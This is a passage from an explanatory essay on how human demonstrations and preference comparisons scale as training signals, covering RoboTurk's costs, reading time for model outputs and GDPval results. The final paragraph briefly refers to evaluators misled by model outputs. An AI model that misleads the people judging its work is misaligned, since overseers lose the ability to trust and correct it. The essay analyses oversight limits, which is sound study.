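A robot demonstration requires a machine as well as a person. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019), 54 people controlled three robot arms over the internet with their smartphones. They found objects in a cluttered bin, stacked cups and bowls into towers, and flattened laundry. In one week they gave 2,144 demonstrations totaling 111 hours, or about three minutes each.

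Only one person could use an arm at a time, so others had to queue. Each arm recorded about 37 hours of demonstrations that week. Once the arms were busy, more volunteers could not have increased the total much, although more arms could have. On average, operators rated both mental and physical demand around the middle of a 21-point scale, so the work was not light even with a phone.

Mandlekar and colleagues do not give a cost in dollars, but at \$20 an hour, the operators' recorded time would cost about \$2,200, or roughly \$1 per demonstration. This estimate excludes the robots, the staff who monitored them for safety, and the work of resetting the objects by hand after each attempt.

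More data also did not immediately produce a working robot. When the researchers cloned all the laundry demonstrations, the policy failed because people had flattened the cloth in many different ways. They had some success after keeping only the parts in which the arm reached for a corner of a towel and lifted it. Newer cloning methods such as diffusion policy handle this variety better, so the failure may have been due more to the methods of 2019 than to the data.

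Comparisons take much less human time than demonstrations. At the four seconds per pair typical of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, 111 hours would be enough for about 100,000 comparisons. But producing the clips also takes robot time. Two complete attempts at a three-minute task occupy a real arm for six minutes, plus the time to reset the objects twice. Short clips, simulations and recordings of earlier attempts reduce this time. Without them, the number of robots may limit comparisons as much as it limits demonstrations.

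### Where each kind stops scaling

Language models can generate new candidates at almost no cost, so a team can keep collecting comparisons as its model improves, but the cost of having people read them does not fall. A pair of Llama 2 responses takes about a minute and a half to read, while a GDPval review takes almost two hours. If a model's reports become ten times longer, people may need ten times as long to judge them. An AI judge can do the reading, but someone still has to check whether it judges well.

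Training a model to imitate people's written answers can make it worse once it writes better than they do. In the original GDPval test, experts judged work by the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as a professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. A team could therefore reserve its demonstration budget for tasks the model still does badly. Preference comparisons remain useful for longer, since an expert who could not improve on either of two reports may still notice which one contains an error.

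Eventually the expert may not notice the system's errors. More labels from misled judges, such as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, would make the problem worse. An expert who cannot tell which treatment is right may also write the wrong answer when asked to demonstrate one. Expert-written criteria can contain the same mistakes, and an AI judge trained to agree with experts also learns the mistakes they share. A program's tests or a proof checker can still catch errors that experts miss, but only in tasks where such checks exist. For the dizzy patient, the nearest equivalent is to find out weeks later whether her dizziness stopped.
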